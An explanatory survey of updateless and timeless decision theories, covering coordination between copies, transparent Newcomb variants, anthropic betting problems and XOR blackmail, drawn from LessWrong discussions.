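An updateful agent can reach the updateless verdict if it thinks it might be the simulation that the predictor is using to make her forecast. Even a causal agent can do this. Suppose that in transparent Newcomb, the predictor runs one exact simulation of the agent and shows it a full box. The agent sees a full box, thinks it equally likely that it is the simulation or the real copy, and cares only about how much money the real copy gets. If the other copy takes one box, its options are worth the following amounts:

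| This copy's choice | If it is the simulation | If it is the real copy | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large box only | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 501,000 |

If the agent is the simulation, taking both boxes causes the predictor to leave the real large box empty. So the causal agent takes one box, and would do so whenever it put the chance of being the simulation above one in a thousand. Its answer would be nearly the same if the other copy took both boxes. A TDT agent that holds the observation fixed also takes one box, because the simulation sees a full box too.

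This also removes the contradiction when a perfect predictor simulates the agent, because an agent that would take both boxes can see a full box only inside the simulation.

The possibility of being a simulation helps less in the bomb problem. Suppose the simulation is shown a bomb. An agent that expects to take Right thinks both copies see a bomb, so it gives itself a probability of one half of being the simulation. If it keeps that probability fixed when it considers Left, it expects Left to cost 500,000 dollars on average, since Left costs nothing in the simulation and 1,000,000 dollars in reality, so it takes Right. If it instead first supposes that it takes Left and then works out which copy it is, it concludes that it is almost certainly the simulation, because the real copy of an agent that takes Left almost never sees a bomb. Left then has a negligible expected cost while Right still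 costs about 100 dollars, so it takes Left.

In each problem, the argument requires the predictor to run a simulation that sees what the real agent would see and can't tell that it is a simulation. Another commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that the predictor may be able to predict accurately without simulating anyone, then suggested the reply that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent might itself be conscious.

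MacAskill's post gives examples of predictors who fall far short of this. If Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where someone was from. The agent would then have no reason to think it was a simulation used to make the forecast. MacAskill argues that FDT would also take both boxes, because on the most natural reading the forecast doesn't depend on the agent's computation. Demski replies that the forecast could still depend weakly on it if, for example, a tenth of Scots chose as they did because of the same childhood fairy tale, though he concedes that this might not be enough to change the prediction.

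The agent must also care about what happens to the real copy. The commenter who asked what the simulation sees describes an agent that cares only about whichever copy it is. Such an agent takes Right, because Left kills it if it is real, and if it is the simulation, it will cease to exist whatever it chooses. By the same reasoning, it would take both boxes in transparent Newcomb.

According to the commenter, UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and can't mark one copy as "me". In the replies, someone objected that even a selfish person would want to commit, before opening their eyes, to taking Left. The commenter agreed, but said that a person who hadn't committed could still defend taking Right.

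## Can copies who see different things coordinate on different actions?

Copies that see different things can coordinate on different actions if they choose a whole plan for what every copy does, but usually not if each copy only looks for its own best act. Wei Dai noticed this when he found a simple problem that UDT1.0 fails, and he wrote UDT1.1 to fix the failure. In his problem, Omega copies an agent, gives each copy a different number, 1 or 2, and tells them what it has done. Each copy must then choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets 10 dollars if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

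Riceissa calls this the number assignment problem and uses it to separate UDT1.0 from UDT1.1. Both UDT1.0 copies answer A, while one UDT1.1 copy answers A and the other answers B. The problem has no predictor, each copy knows its number and the rules, and the copies' interests never conflict, since one gets paid only if the other does. It is a counterexample to Wei Dai's earlier assumption that an agent that accounts for the logical connection between its copies will follow the best overall plan just by finding the best output for its own input.

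### Why looking for the best act fails

Let S be the program that both copies run. A UDT1.0 agent that sees "1" compares S(1) = A with S(1) = B, and for that it needs to know what each supposition implies about S(2), the other copy's answer. Here are the values, in dollars per copy, under four assumptions:

| Assumption about the other copy | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---:|---:|
| It chooses the same letter | 0 | 0 |
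| It chooses the opposite letter | 10 | 10 |
| It chooses independently, with A and B equally likely | 5 | 5 |
| It chooses independently, with A more likely (probability *p*) | 10(1 − *p*) | 10*p* |

Wei Dai discusses the first two rows. The agent expects to lose whatever it does under the first assumption and to win whatever it does under the second. Neither gives it a reason to prefer one letter, so it might as well choose A. The copy that sees "2" reasons the same way and also chooses A, so both get nothing. Under the second assumption, each copy is wrongly certain that the other will choose the opposite letter.

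The last two rows extend his argument to copies that treat each other's choices as independent. If each copy thinks the other is equally likely to choose A or B, the options tie again. If each thinks the other will probably choose A, B is the better option for each, so both choose B.

A tie-breaking rule that depended on the number, such as "A on 1 and B on 2", would solve this problem. It would fail in a game where Omega pays the copies for choosing the same letter, because the first three assumptions produce ties there too and the rule would make the copies choose different letters. Any fixed rule makes the copies choose either the same letter, as "always A" does, or different letters, so it loses one of the two games.

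Some readers of Wei Dai's post thought the problem was easy, and one explained how he would solve it. Wei Dai replied that the post already contains a solution, and that he was asking whether an agent could find it by considering logical correlations alone. He wanted an algorithm that would handle this problem and every other decision problem it might face.

He suspected that TDT has the same bug but didn't know the theory well enough to be sure. Under the formula given in the first section, it does. A timeless agent that sees "1" conditions on being the first copy. The second copy still exists in the same world, but the agent can't infer from its own number what that copy will do. When it supposes that its computation returns A on "1", it still has to assume what the computation returns on "2", so it gets the values in the table. The three ways of updating that gave different verdicts in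 the hitchhiker problem all give the same result here, because the agent's number doesn't depend on its choice. Updateful FDT over acts and FDT as printed in 2017 fail in the same way.

### How choosing a plan succeeds

A UDT1.1 agent puts its number aside and ranks the four possible policies:

| Choice on 1 | Choice on 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---:|
| A | A | 0 |
| A | B | 10 |
| B | A | 10 |
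| B | B | 0 |

Two policies tie for best, so UDT1.1 also needs a tie-breaking rule. If the rule is to take whichever policy comes first in the table, both copies settle on "A on 1, B on 2". The copy that sees 1 then chooses A, and the copy that sees 2 chooses B.

The copies must share this rule. If the first copy settled on "A on 1, B on 2" and the second on "B on 1, A on 2", each would be following an optimal policy, but both would choose A. If each broke the tie with its own coin toss, they would coordinate only half the time and average 5 dollars each. UDT1.1 copies share a rule because they run the same program, which picks a policy before it uses its number. The rule doesn't have to be designed for the particular game. In the game that rewards matching letters, taking the first of the best policies gives "A on both", which wins.

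An updateful agent that chooses policies also solves the problem. After the first copy conditions on having seen "1", its world still contains both copies, and its payment still depends on both entries of the policy. It therefore ranks the four policies exactly as in the table. The second copy ranks them the same way, and a shared tie-breaking rule ensures that both choose the same policy. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, the two rankings differed.

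A small change to the payments makes updating matter here too. Suppose that when the letters differ, the copy that chose A gets 20 dollars and the copy that chose B gets 10, and that each copy cares only about its own money. After updating, the copy that sees 1 prefers "A on 1, B on 2" and the copy that sees 2 prefers "B on 1, A on 2". Both choose A and get nothing. Before Omega hands out the numbers, the agent is equally likely to receive either one, so both policies are worth 15 dollars on average. An agent that ranks the policies as it would have before seeing its number can break the tie and coordinate.

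Wei Dai's fix assumes that all the agents have the same source code and the same preferences. He later described a case it doesn't cover, in which two agents are identical except for their preferences. Each chooses C or D. If they choose alike, both get nothing. If they choose differently, the one that chose D gets 5 and the other gets 4. The agents have no common utility function for ranking the policies, and Wei Dai saw no principled way for them to decide which should get the 5.

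He had already concluded from the original problem that if logical correlation can't guarantee a good result even when the agents share the same preferences, it probably can't guarantee a "good and fair" one when they want different things. He suggested working from the top down instead, by specifying a fair way to merge the agents' preferences and then finding a way to get them to join.

### Could UDT1.0 succeed with better beliefs?

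Wei Dai's argument against UDT1.0 relies on each copy reasoning about the other in the same way, which the theory doesn't strictly require. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes the theory formally. Anyone who specifies a UDT1.0 agent must supply a "mathematical intuition" function M, and the definition doesn't determine what M should be. M takes an input, an output and a possible history of the world, and returns the probability of that history if the agent's program gives that output on that input.

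In comments on Wei Dai's post, McAllister argued that some UDT1.0 agents therefore solve the number assignment problem without the revision. One such agent has the following beliefs:

| Copy | Supposes it chooses | Expects the other to choose | Total for both copies |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | A | B | 20 |
| 1 | B | B | 0 |
| 2 | A | A | 0 |
| 2 | B | A | 20 |

The first copy chooses A because it is sure that the second will choose B, and the second chooses B because it is sure that the first will choose A, so both predictions are correct.

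Nesov called this cheating, because anyone who may pick the agent's beliefs can make it do anything, and could also "prove" that some UDT1.0 agent makes the worst possible choice. McAllister responded by proposing three conditions on M that don't refer to the right answer. The agent must be certain what would follow from each output. It must get the utility it expects from the output it chooses. And if someone interfered with the program to change a single output, the result must be the one M predicted for that output. He then checked every case and found that only the version of M in the table and its mirror image meet all three conditions. The copies win with either version.

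McAllister said the agent's builder could choose between the two with a tie-breaking rule such as alphabetical order. Nesov objected that a builder doesn't get to choose M's answers for a particular game, because mathematical intuition is supposed to be a general algorithm that works out what would follow from each output. Nothing in the problem favours one version of M over its mirror image, so a sound algorithm ought to be uncertain between them. He allowed, though, that a slight lean toward one version might be enough for the copies to coordinate.

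Wei Dai wasn't sure that McAllister had answered Nesov. He asked whether the three conditions would help with agents who want different things, as in the game with C and D, and couldn't see how they would. McAllister didn't expect the conditions to be enough in general, even with a tie-breaking rule, and thought the third might rule out every successful agent in some other game.

An agent can also meet the conditions and still do badly. They require each copy to foresee the other's choice correctly, treat it as fixed and do the best it can in response. Choices that meet this requirement form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. In the number assignment problem, both equilibria in which neither copy randomises also give the best possible result. That isn't true of a game that another LessWrong user described, in which Alice and Bob sit in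 separate rooms with two buttons each. If both press button 1, each wins $100. If both press button 2, each wins $200, and if they press different buttons, they win nothing.

Suppose that one program plays both parts and sees its name on the wall. If it believes in each room that its counterpart will press button 1, it presses button 1 and wins 100 dollars. These beliefs pass all three of McAllister's tests, because the expectation is accurate and switching alone would win nothing. A UDT1.1 agent ranks the four policies and wins 200 dollars by pressing button 2 in both rooms. UDT1.0 would also win 200 dollars if the program saw exactly the same thing in both rooms, because one output would then determine both presses.

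The same LessWrong user gave another game that they said UDT1.0 can't solve, even though it has only one equilibrium. An experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. Each player wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Whether UDT1.0 fails depends on what it assumes about the other player. If it treats the other's choice as independent, obeying is better whatever the other does, so it obeys. But if it knows the instructions differ and assumes both players will press the same button, then whichever button it presses, exactly one player will obey and each will win $100. The two options tie, so it may well disobey. Wei Dai has since written that UDT1.0 can probably coordinate some agents that see different things, and that others need UDT1.1.

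Nesov explained why it is easier to find a plan for both copies than to find the right action from each copy's point of view. Before the numbers are handed out, there is one agent, and its decision about how to respond to each number controls both copies. It is much less clear how a copy that has seen "1" could control a copy that has seen "2". He still expected a solution to exist for the separate copies, because the same coordination problem can arise between two unrelated agents that never shared a starting point.

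### A box that depends on two responses

UDT1.0 can fail in the same way when there is only one agent and no copies. Take transparent Newcomb, but suppose that the predictor fills the large box only if she forecasts that the agent would take one box on seeing it full *and also* on seeing it empty. The values below are calculated from this rule, first for a perfect predictor and then for one who recognises agents that would take one box in both cases, and agents that wouldn't, 99 per cent of the time:

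| Both boxes full | Large box empty | Perfect predictor | Right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Take one | Take one | 1,000,000 | 990,000 |
| Take one | Take both | 1,000 | 10,990 |
| Take both | Take one | 0 | 10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | 1,000 | 11,000 |

UDT1.1 picks the first policy. A UDT1.0 agent that expects to take both boxes whatever it sees has to change both responses to gain anything, but it considers only one at a time. With a perfect predictor, changing only its response to a full box still leaves it with 1,000 dollars, because the predictor leaves the box empty if the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. Changing only its response to an empty box leaves it with nothing. If the predictor sometimes errs, either change on its own makes the agent slightly worse off.

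Whether the agent gets stuck with 1,000 dollars depends on what it expects itself to do. Suppose that the predictor is perfect, the large box is empty, and the agent thinks it would take one box with probability *q* if it saw the large box full. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000*q* dollars and taking both is worth 1,000, so the agent takes both only if *q* is below 0.001. It therefore gets stuck only if it is almost certain that it would take both boxes on seeing the large one full. With a smaller prize, it gets stuck at much higher values of *q*. If the large box could hold only 2,000 dollars, an agent facing an empty box would take both unless *q* were above 0.5.

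An agent that follows the best policy must leave the small box behind even when the large one is empty. A perfect predictor never leaves the large box empty for such an agent, but with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, the agent gets nothing in one case out of a hundred. The policy version of FDT therefore gives the same advice here that Schwarz attributed to FDT in the ordinary transparent problem.

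Even if it chooses policies, an agent that updates by holding its observation fixed takes both boxes after seeing that the large one is empty. Given that observation, every policy that takes both boxes is worth 1,000 dollars and every policy that takes one is worth nothing. The number assignment problem was easier for such an agent because both entries of the policy affected its payment in the world it was in. Here, the entry for a full box only affects whether the large box is full, and the agent already takes it as given that the box is empty. If the predictor can err, an agent that supposes a policy and then conditions on the empty box also takes both.

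An updateful agent that infers causes first and then supposes a policy can do better. When it sees an empty box, it still treats the contents as depending on its policy, so it usually takes one box. But if it was already about 99 per cent sure that it would follow the best policy, it concludes from the empty box that the predictor misread it. It then expects that the predictor would also have misread a policy of taking both boxes and filled the box, so it takes both. The same problem arises in the bomb case, where an agent that is confident it will choose correctly loses its reason to do so.

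### When is one act at a time enough?

UDT1.1 avoids these failures but requires a very large amount of computation. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of posts on making updateless decision theory practical, looks for environments in which an agent doesn't need UDT1.1. The first post treats the agent's possible situations as players in one large game. If the agent is updateless, all the players have the same utility function, but the game can still have equilibria that are worse than the best policy. A UDT1.0 agent plays as if its choice were independent of the other players' choices. If the agent updates, the players no longer even share a utility function, because each cares only about the branch it is in.

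The number of policies grows extremely fast with the number of choices. Suppose that an agent makes ten choices in a row, each between two acts, and that before each choice after the first it sees one of two things. It could face a choice with any of 1,023 different histories, and a policy has to specify an act for each of them, so there are 2<sup>1023</sup> policies, or about 9 × 10<sup>307</sup>. No shortcut that avoids considering them all works in every environment. As *UDT1.01* points out, for any policy there could be an environment that rewards the agent for following exactly that policy and punishes any deviation. An agent that hadn't considered the policy couldn't know that it would be rewarded for following it.

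The search is easy when a policy's value is the sum of separate contributions, one from each response. The agent can then maximise each contribution separately, and UDT1.0 finds the best policy. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma with a fair coin, for example, being willing to pay on one side of the coin adds 4,950 dollars to the average payoff, whatever the agent would do on the other.

In the number assignment problem, the contributions aren't separate. If the first copy chooses A with probability *a* and the second independently chooses A with probability *b*, they choose different letters with probability

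$$a + b - 2ab$$

Because of the product *ab*, the first copy can't tell whether choosing A more often would help without knowing what the second copy does. It helps if *b* is below one half and hurts if *b* is above one half.

UDT1.0 succeeds when the response to each observation contributes separately to expected utility, but it can also succeed when the contributions are not separate. Under Drescher's original rule for transparent Newcomb, the gain from one-boxing when the box is full depends slightly on what the agent would do if it were empty. The gain is large in either case, so UDT1.0 still reaches the best policy. It can fail only when the best response to one observation depends on the response to another.

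Diffractor's second post turns the idea of separate contributions into a condition on the environment. In a *locally affine* environment, changing how likely the agent is to take an act in one situation has the same effect on the probability of the next observation, whatever the agent does in other situations. Such environments are also far simpler to describe, because the description only has to list the effect of each response, not of each complete policy.

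Even this condition doesn't guarantee that UDT1.0 finds the best policy, because it concerns the probabilities of observations and not the agent's expected utility. Diffractor's "Surprise Game" shows the difference. The agent can accept a safe 0.5 units of utility or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if the monster is prepared, and the monster is prepared with the same probability *p* as the agent's probability of fighting. The expected utility is

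$$0.5(1-p) + p(1-p) = 0.5 + 0.5p - p^2$$

which is highest when the agent fights a quarter of the time, for 0.5625 units. Each probability changes at a steady rate as *p* changes, but the expected utility doesn't, because the chance of fighting and the chance of winning multiply. In more complicated versions, the best act in one situation can depend on what the agent does in another, and UDT1.0 can again miss the best policy.

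Diffractor therefore settles for gradual improvement. The agent estimates what it does in each situation, works out whether doing slightly more of some act would raise its expected utility, and adjusts. In a cruder version, the agent performs whichever act it should do more of. In the Surprise Game, it fights whenever it thinks its chance of fighting is below a quarter and otherwise plays safe. If it predicts itself well, its estimate stays close to a quarter, and it fights about as often as it should.

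Gradual improvement works in the number assignment problem only if the copies differ in some way at the start. If both begin with the same probability of choosing A, they adjust it by the same amount, converge on one half, and win only half the time. If their starting probabilities differ even slightly, the difference grows until one always chooses A and the other always chooses B. In the problem with two responses and a fallible predictor, an agent that starts nearly certain to take both boxes in either case never leaves that policy. Diffractor expects traps like this to matter less in realistic problems, which involve so many situations that some small change will usually help. The posts rely on the usual arguments about gradual improvement for this claim and don't prove it.

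## Should copies act on evidence about which copy they are?

A copy can have good evidence about which copy it is and still do badly by acting on it, if all the copies make the decision together. In a problem that Yudkowsky posed in 2009, copies that follow an updateful theory accept a bet that they would all have rejected before they woke up, while copies that follow UDT refuse it.

An agent goes to sleep, and a coin flip determines where twenty copies of it will wake. On heads, eighteen wake in green rooms and two in red rooms. On tails, two wake in green rooms and eighteen in red. The experimenter asks the copies in green rooms whether to pay 1 dollar to each copy in a green room and take 3 dollars from each copy in a red room, and does so only if they all say yes. The copies care equally about all twenty. Yudkowsky's version uses a binary digit of pi as the coin, but the verdicts below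 assume that no copy can compute the digit, so it works like an ordinary coin.

### The bet before and after waking

If the green-room copies all say yes, the twenty copies together gain 18 − 6 = 12 dollars on heads and lose 54 − 2 = 52 dollars on tails. Before the agent goes to sleep, the bet is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(12) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-52) = -20$$

dollars. A copy that wakes in a green room then updates. Eighteen copies in twenty see green on heads and only two in twenty on tails, so it becomes 90 per cent sure of heads. The same bet is now worth

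$$0.9(12) + 0.1(-52) = +5.60$$

dollars. Refusing is worth nothing in either calculation.

UDT1.0 and the printed FDT use the first figure and refuse. UDT1.1 also refuses. Copies in red rooms have no vote, so only the policy's entry for green rooms matters, and choosing a whole policy doesn't change the answer. A TDT agent conditions on being in a green room, then supposes that its computation returns "yes", which means that every green-room copy says yes. It therefore uses the second figure and accepts. Both kinds of updateful FDT also accept, and the difference in how they update doesn't matter here because the colour of the room doesn't depend on the vote. EDT accepts too, since one copy's "yes" is strong evidence that the others will say yes. A CDT agent's answer depends on what it expects the other copies to do.

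*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2011) stresses that selfish and altruistic copies can reach different decisions even when they agree on all the facts. A selfish copy in a green room would accept because it gains a dollar however the coin fell. Yudkowsky rules out selfishness as the explanation with a second version, in which the copies care only about the number of paperclips in the world. A unanimous "yes" creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. The bet's expected value is −1 paperclip before waking and +0.6 afterwards, so the conflict remains.

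### Counting the copies twice

On heads, each of the eighteen green-room copies credits its "yes" with the whole 12-dollar gain, although the group gains that sum only once. On tails, only two copies credit themselves with the 52-dollar loss. When a copy supposes that their shared computation returns "yes", it has already taken every green-room vote into account. If it also updates on being in a green room, it gives heads nine times the weight of tails because heads has nine times as many voters. But having more voters does not multiply the payoff, since the experimenter carries out one bet either way.

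The extra weight would be appropriate if each "yes" triggered a separate bet on the same terms. The copies would then gain 18 × 12 = 216 dollars on heads and lose 2 × 52 = 104 on tails, for an average gain of 56, so the agent would want to accept even before going to sleep. A copy that considered only its own bet would value it at 5.60 dollars, and multiplying by the average of ten green-room copies also gives 56. But a TDT agent would apply the 90 per cent probability of heads to the total from all the bets and get 184 dollars. It would be right to accept but would greatly overestimate the gain.

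The number of copies doesn't have to vary for this to happen. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses an example by Paul Christiano, in which an agent thinks a mathematical statement is 50 per cent likely to be true and checks it on a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time. The calculator shows "true". Suppose the universe contains many copies of the agent in the same position, and the agent cares about their total winnings. Updating gives odds of 99 to 1. But if the statement is true, 99 per cent of the copies see "true" and win the same bet as the agent, and if it is false, only 1 per cent see "true" and lose. An evidential agent that counts these copies multiplies its odds by 99 again, so it will bet at 9,801 to 1. Christiano thinks 99 to 1 is clearly correct. He concludes that an evidential agent shouldn't update before it calculates expected utility, because counting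 the copies already has the same effect as updating.

### Ordinary people in place of copies

Psy-Kosh, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, pointed out that the problem doesn't need copies. In his version, twenty people draw marbles from a bucket that is either mostly green or mostly red. *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* simplifies this to ten people who want to raise money for charity. The organiser flips a coin. On heads, she picks one of them at random as a "decider", and on tails she picks nine. She tells each person privately whether they are a decider, then asks the deciders to say "yea" or "nay". If they all say "yea", she donates 1,000 dollars on tails but 100 on heads. If they all say "nay", she donates 700 dollars either way. If they disagree, she donates nothing.

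| Calculation | All say "yea" | All say "nay" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before anyone learns their role | 0.5(1,000) + 0.5(100) = 550 | 700 |
| After learning "I am a decider" | 0.9(1,000) + 0.1(100) = 910 | 700 |

The 90 per cent comes from ordinary Bayesian updating, since each person has a nine-in-ten chance of being a decider if the coin lands tails and a one-in-ten chance if it lands heads. If the deciders all reason alike, those who follow UDT say "nay", and those who follow TDT or updateful FDT say "yea".

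Several commenters objected that the figure of 910 assumes that all the other deciders also say "yea". A causal agent treats their choices as independent of its own, so it should say "yea" only if it thinks each of the others is more than about 71 per cent likely to do so. A timeless agent can justify the assumption because it regards all the answers as outputs of the same reasoning.

Another commenter imagined ten doors, with a rock behind each decider's door, and an outsider who opens one door before making the decision. If she opens a door at random and finds a rock, "yea" really is worth 910 dollars. If she finds none, she can say "nay" and get 700, so her average is 805 dollars. But if a host who knows where the rocks are always shows her one, she would see a rock however the coin fell. She would learn nothing from it and should say "nay". The deciders as a group are in this second position.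 As one reply put it, an individual who learns that they are a decider should be 90 per cent sure of tails, but the group of deciders learns nothing, because there is always such a group.

### Sharing out responsibility

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on reasoning about one's own place in the world, suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy might keep the 90 per cent but claim only a share of the result. On heads, a green-room copy is one of eighteen voters, so it counts one eighteenth of the gain. On tails, it counts half of the loss. The bet is then worth

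$$0.9\left(\tfrac{12}{18}\right) - 0.1\left(\tfrac{52}{2}\right) = -2$$

dollars, and the copy refuses. The same method makes "yea" worth 110 dollars in Psy-Kosh's problem and "nay" worth 140. In each problem, updating multiplies the weight of an outcome by the number of voters, and dividing responsibility cancels this exactly. The results are the original figures divided by the average number of voters, which is ten in Yudkowsky's problem and five in Psy-Kosh's.

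Dividing responsibility leaves the agent's beliefs alone but changes how much it cares about the result. Yudkowsky's first reaction to the suggestion was "Ewwww". One commenter on Psy-Kosh's problem accepted it, writing that anyone who updates on the coin must also adjust what they care about. The discussion of *SUDT*, a simplified updateless theory, also acknowledges that updating can be reinterpreted as a change in the utility function. The agent must share responsibility with everyone whose vote is correlated with its own, not just with its copies. Nobody in Psy-Kosh's problem has a copy, so an agent that counted only copies would take full responsibility and still say "yea".

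No such adjustment is needed if the experimenter picks one green-room copy at random and follows its answer. A copy's answer then matters only if she picks that copy, which has a probability of 1/18 on heads and 1/2 on tails. When the copy also conditions on being picked, its odds on heads return from 9:1 to even, and it refuses.

### Changing how a copy updates

A copy could also keep its utility function and update differently. The 90 per cent depends on an *anthropic assumption*, a rule for what an observer should infer from being one of several possible observers. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* compares three:

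| Rule | Comparison of heads and tails | Probability of heads | Value of a joint "yes" |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Self-indication assumption (SIA): count the observers who see this | 18 against 2 | 90% | +5.60 |
| Self-sampling assumption (SSA), all observers: use the share who see this | 18/20 against 2/20 | 90% | +5.60 |
| SSA, minimal: rule out only worlds where nobody sees this | Someone sees green in both | 50% | −20 |

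An evidential or timeless agent that uses the minimal rule refuses the bet. A causal agent may need SIA instead, because it doesn't count the other copies' votes as its own. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves a similar result for the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory between wakings. When she wakes, a "thirder", following SIA, gives heads a probability of one third, while a "halfer" gives it one half. If Beauty's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each waking, a causal thirder maximises her expected payoff as judged beforehand, but a causal halfer can fail to because she gives too little weight to the tails wakings.

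The two versions of the green-room bet show how the combinations differ:

| Agent | One bet for the group | A separate bet for each green-room copy |
|---|---|---|
| UDT | Refuses (−20) | Accepts (+56) |
| EDT or TDT, 90% sure of heads | Accepts (+5.60) | Accepts (+184) |
| EDT or TDT, 50% sure of heads | Refuses (−20) | Accepts (+56) |
| CDT, 90% sure of heads | Depends on the other copies | Accepts (+5.60) |
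| CDT, 50% sure of heads | Refuses | Refuses (−20) |

EDT with the minimal rule agrees with UDT in both columns, while CDT with SIA agrees with it only for separate bets. Armstrong notes that an evidential agent using SSA generally makes the same decisions as a causal agent using SIA, so we can't infer an agent's probabilities or its decision theory from its choices alone. His own anthropic decision theory, which he describes as UDT and FDT applied to such problems, selects the best linked decision directly, without using these probabilities.

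### How well do these repairs work?

Jessica Taylor, in *In memoryless Cartesian environments*, examines problems in which an agent remembers nothing and sees only its current observation. She proves that every policy UDT would choose is consistent with CDT and SIA: an agent that expects to follow the policy elsewhere can't gain by changing one act. But worse policies can also pass this test, as the group bet shows. If every other green-room copy refuses, one copy can't change the result, so refusing passes. If they all accept, a copy that refuses gives up an expected 5.60 dollars, so accepting passes too. When the others each say yes with probability *p*, a copy's own "yes" is worth

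$$10.8\,p^{17} - 5.2\,p$$

dollars, which is positive only if *p* is above about 0.955. Causal copies that are confident of each other's acceptance will therefore all accept a bet worth −20 dollars.

In a comment on Taylor's post, Caspar Oesterheld showed that the policies UDT would choose are also consistent with EDT and minimal SSA. An agent using this combination assumes that if it changes its action, every copy with the same observation does too, so refusing is the only consistent policy in the green rooms. Wei Dai objected that ruling out histories without the current observation is "at best useless busywork" and could prevent copies that see different things from coordinating. He thought the result would be close to UDT1.0 without that step and with more realistic beliefs about the other copies.

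He has since ranked UDT1.0 above EDT with SSA, and EDT with SSA above CDT with SIA. CDT with SIA can't coordinate even copies that see the same thing. EDT with SSA can, but it can't coordinate any copies that see different things, while UDT1.0 can coordinate some of them.

The minimal rule also fails if the voters can tell themselves apart. Suppose one of the deciders in Psy-Kosh's problem is called Ann. Her evidence is "Ann is a decider", and if the coin lands heads, there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone has this evidence. Even the minimal rule therefore makes her 90 per cent sure of tails, and she says "yea" if she expects the other deciders to choose as she does. Numbering the doors in Yudkowsky's problem would have the same effect if the experimenter assigned the colours at random.

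Oesterheld acknowledges that his result fails when agents with different observations still make matching decisions, as Vincent Conitzer had shown with another example. He suggests that an agent should identify with everything perfectly correlated with it. Ann would then ask only whether there was any decider, return to a probability of 50 per cent, and say "nay".

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a broader class of ways to repair CDT, including theories that give an agent beliefs about its future actions as well as its present situation. The paper requires that these beliefs not depend on the agent's utility function.

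### Keeping the update and accepting the bet

Yudkowsky took the green rooms as an argument against updating on anthropic evidence at all, but he worried that an agent that never updated on its own existence might be unable to reject the idea that it was a Boltzmann brain, a mind that forms briefly through random fluctuations. Wei Dai replied that a UDT agent doesn't need to decide whether it is one. It can act for the sake of its copies in stable worlds, because its decisions have most of their value there.

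*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends the opposite response, which is to keep the update even if it leads to bets like this one. It considers a pair of bets against Sleeping Beauty. On Sunday, she can bet 15 dollars at even odds that the coin will land heads. Each time she wakes, she can take a bet that loses 20 dollars on heads and wins 5 on tails, with tiny bonuses to make each offer attractive. An evidential thirder reasons that if she accepts once she will accept at every waking, so the second offer is worth

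$$\tfrac{2}{3}(10) - \tfrac{1}{3}(20) = 0$$

dollars before the bonus, and she takes it. She then loses about 5 dollars however the coin lands.

According to the post, Beauty would avoid this loss if she could commit on Sunday, since she would agree to take only the first bet. If she can't commit, she will wake up believing that tails is more likely, and on this view she has no reason to decide as though it were still Sunday. The post compares this to committing to pay in counterfactual mugging when given the chance, but refusing if one first learns of the problem after the coin has landed. By the same reasoning, the agent in Yudkowsky's problem would commit to refusing if it could do so before going to sleep, but without a commitment its green-room copies would accept.

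The post also objects to choosing an anthropic assumption in order to make a decision theory work. Beauty's probability for heads would then depend on whether she was a causal or an evidential agent and on how much she cared about her other wakings, neither of which is evidence about the coin.

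## Do timeless and updateful functional decision theory ever disagree?

TDT and updateful FDT give the same verdict on every problem if both choose between acts and both handle the observation in the same way. It is hard to be more definite, because neither theory fully specifies how to handle the observation, and updateful FDT has no founding paper. An agent following either theory could use any of the three procedures described for the hitchhiker problem. Inferring causes gave a different verdict from the other two procedures in that problem, while supposing and then conditioning is the one that differs in a problem about a blackmail letter.

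### The blackmail letter

An agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it 1,000,000 dollars. It doesn't know whether the rumour is true. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out, and also forecasts what the agent would do if it received a letter from her asking for 1,000 dollars. She sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

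- The house has no termites, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule. The problem is known as XOR blackmail, after the logical term "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two things is true. It appears in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a second paper presenting FDT, and in the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, who credit it to a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. If the predictor never errs, there are four cases:

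| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay | No letter, loses 1,000,000 | Letter, loses 1,000 |
| Agent would refuse | Letter, loses 1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

The agent's answer affects when the letter arrives but has no effect on the termites. Let *t* be the probability of termites before any letter comes. The two dispositions are then worth

$$\text{pay: } -1{,}000{,}000\,t - 1{,}000\,(1-t) \qquad\quad \text{refuse: } -1{,}000{,}000\,t$$

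dollars. Refusing is better by 1,000(1 − *t*), so agents that follow UDT1.0, UDT1.1 or FDT as printed all refuse. *Cheating Death in Damascus* reaches the same verdict but puts the difference at a full 1,000 dollars, because its calculation charges a payer even when no letter arrives.

A CDT agent also refuses, since paying can't get rid of termites. An EDT agent pays because, once it has the letter, paying would prove that the house is sound and refusing would prove that it is infested. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that knowing in advance that it will pay doesn't stop the agent from paying.

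### Three ways to respond

Neither paper covers an agent that updates on the letter and then supposes different outputs of its decision procedure, so the values below are this report's own calculations. They assume a perfect predictor, even odds of termites, and an agent that began equally likely to pay or refuse. For this agent, the letter alone does not change the probability of termites.

| Procedure | Suppose it pays | Suppose it refuses | Verdict |
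|---|---:|---:|---|
| Holding the observation fixed | −501,000 | −500,000 | Refuses |
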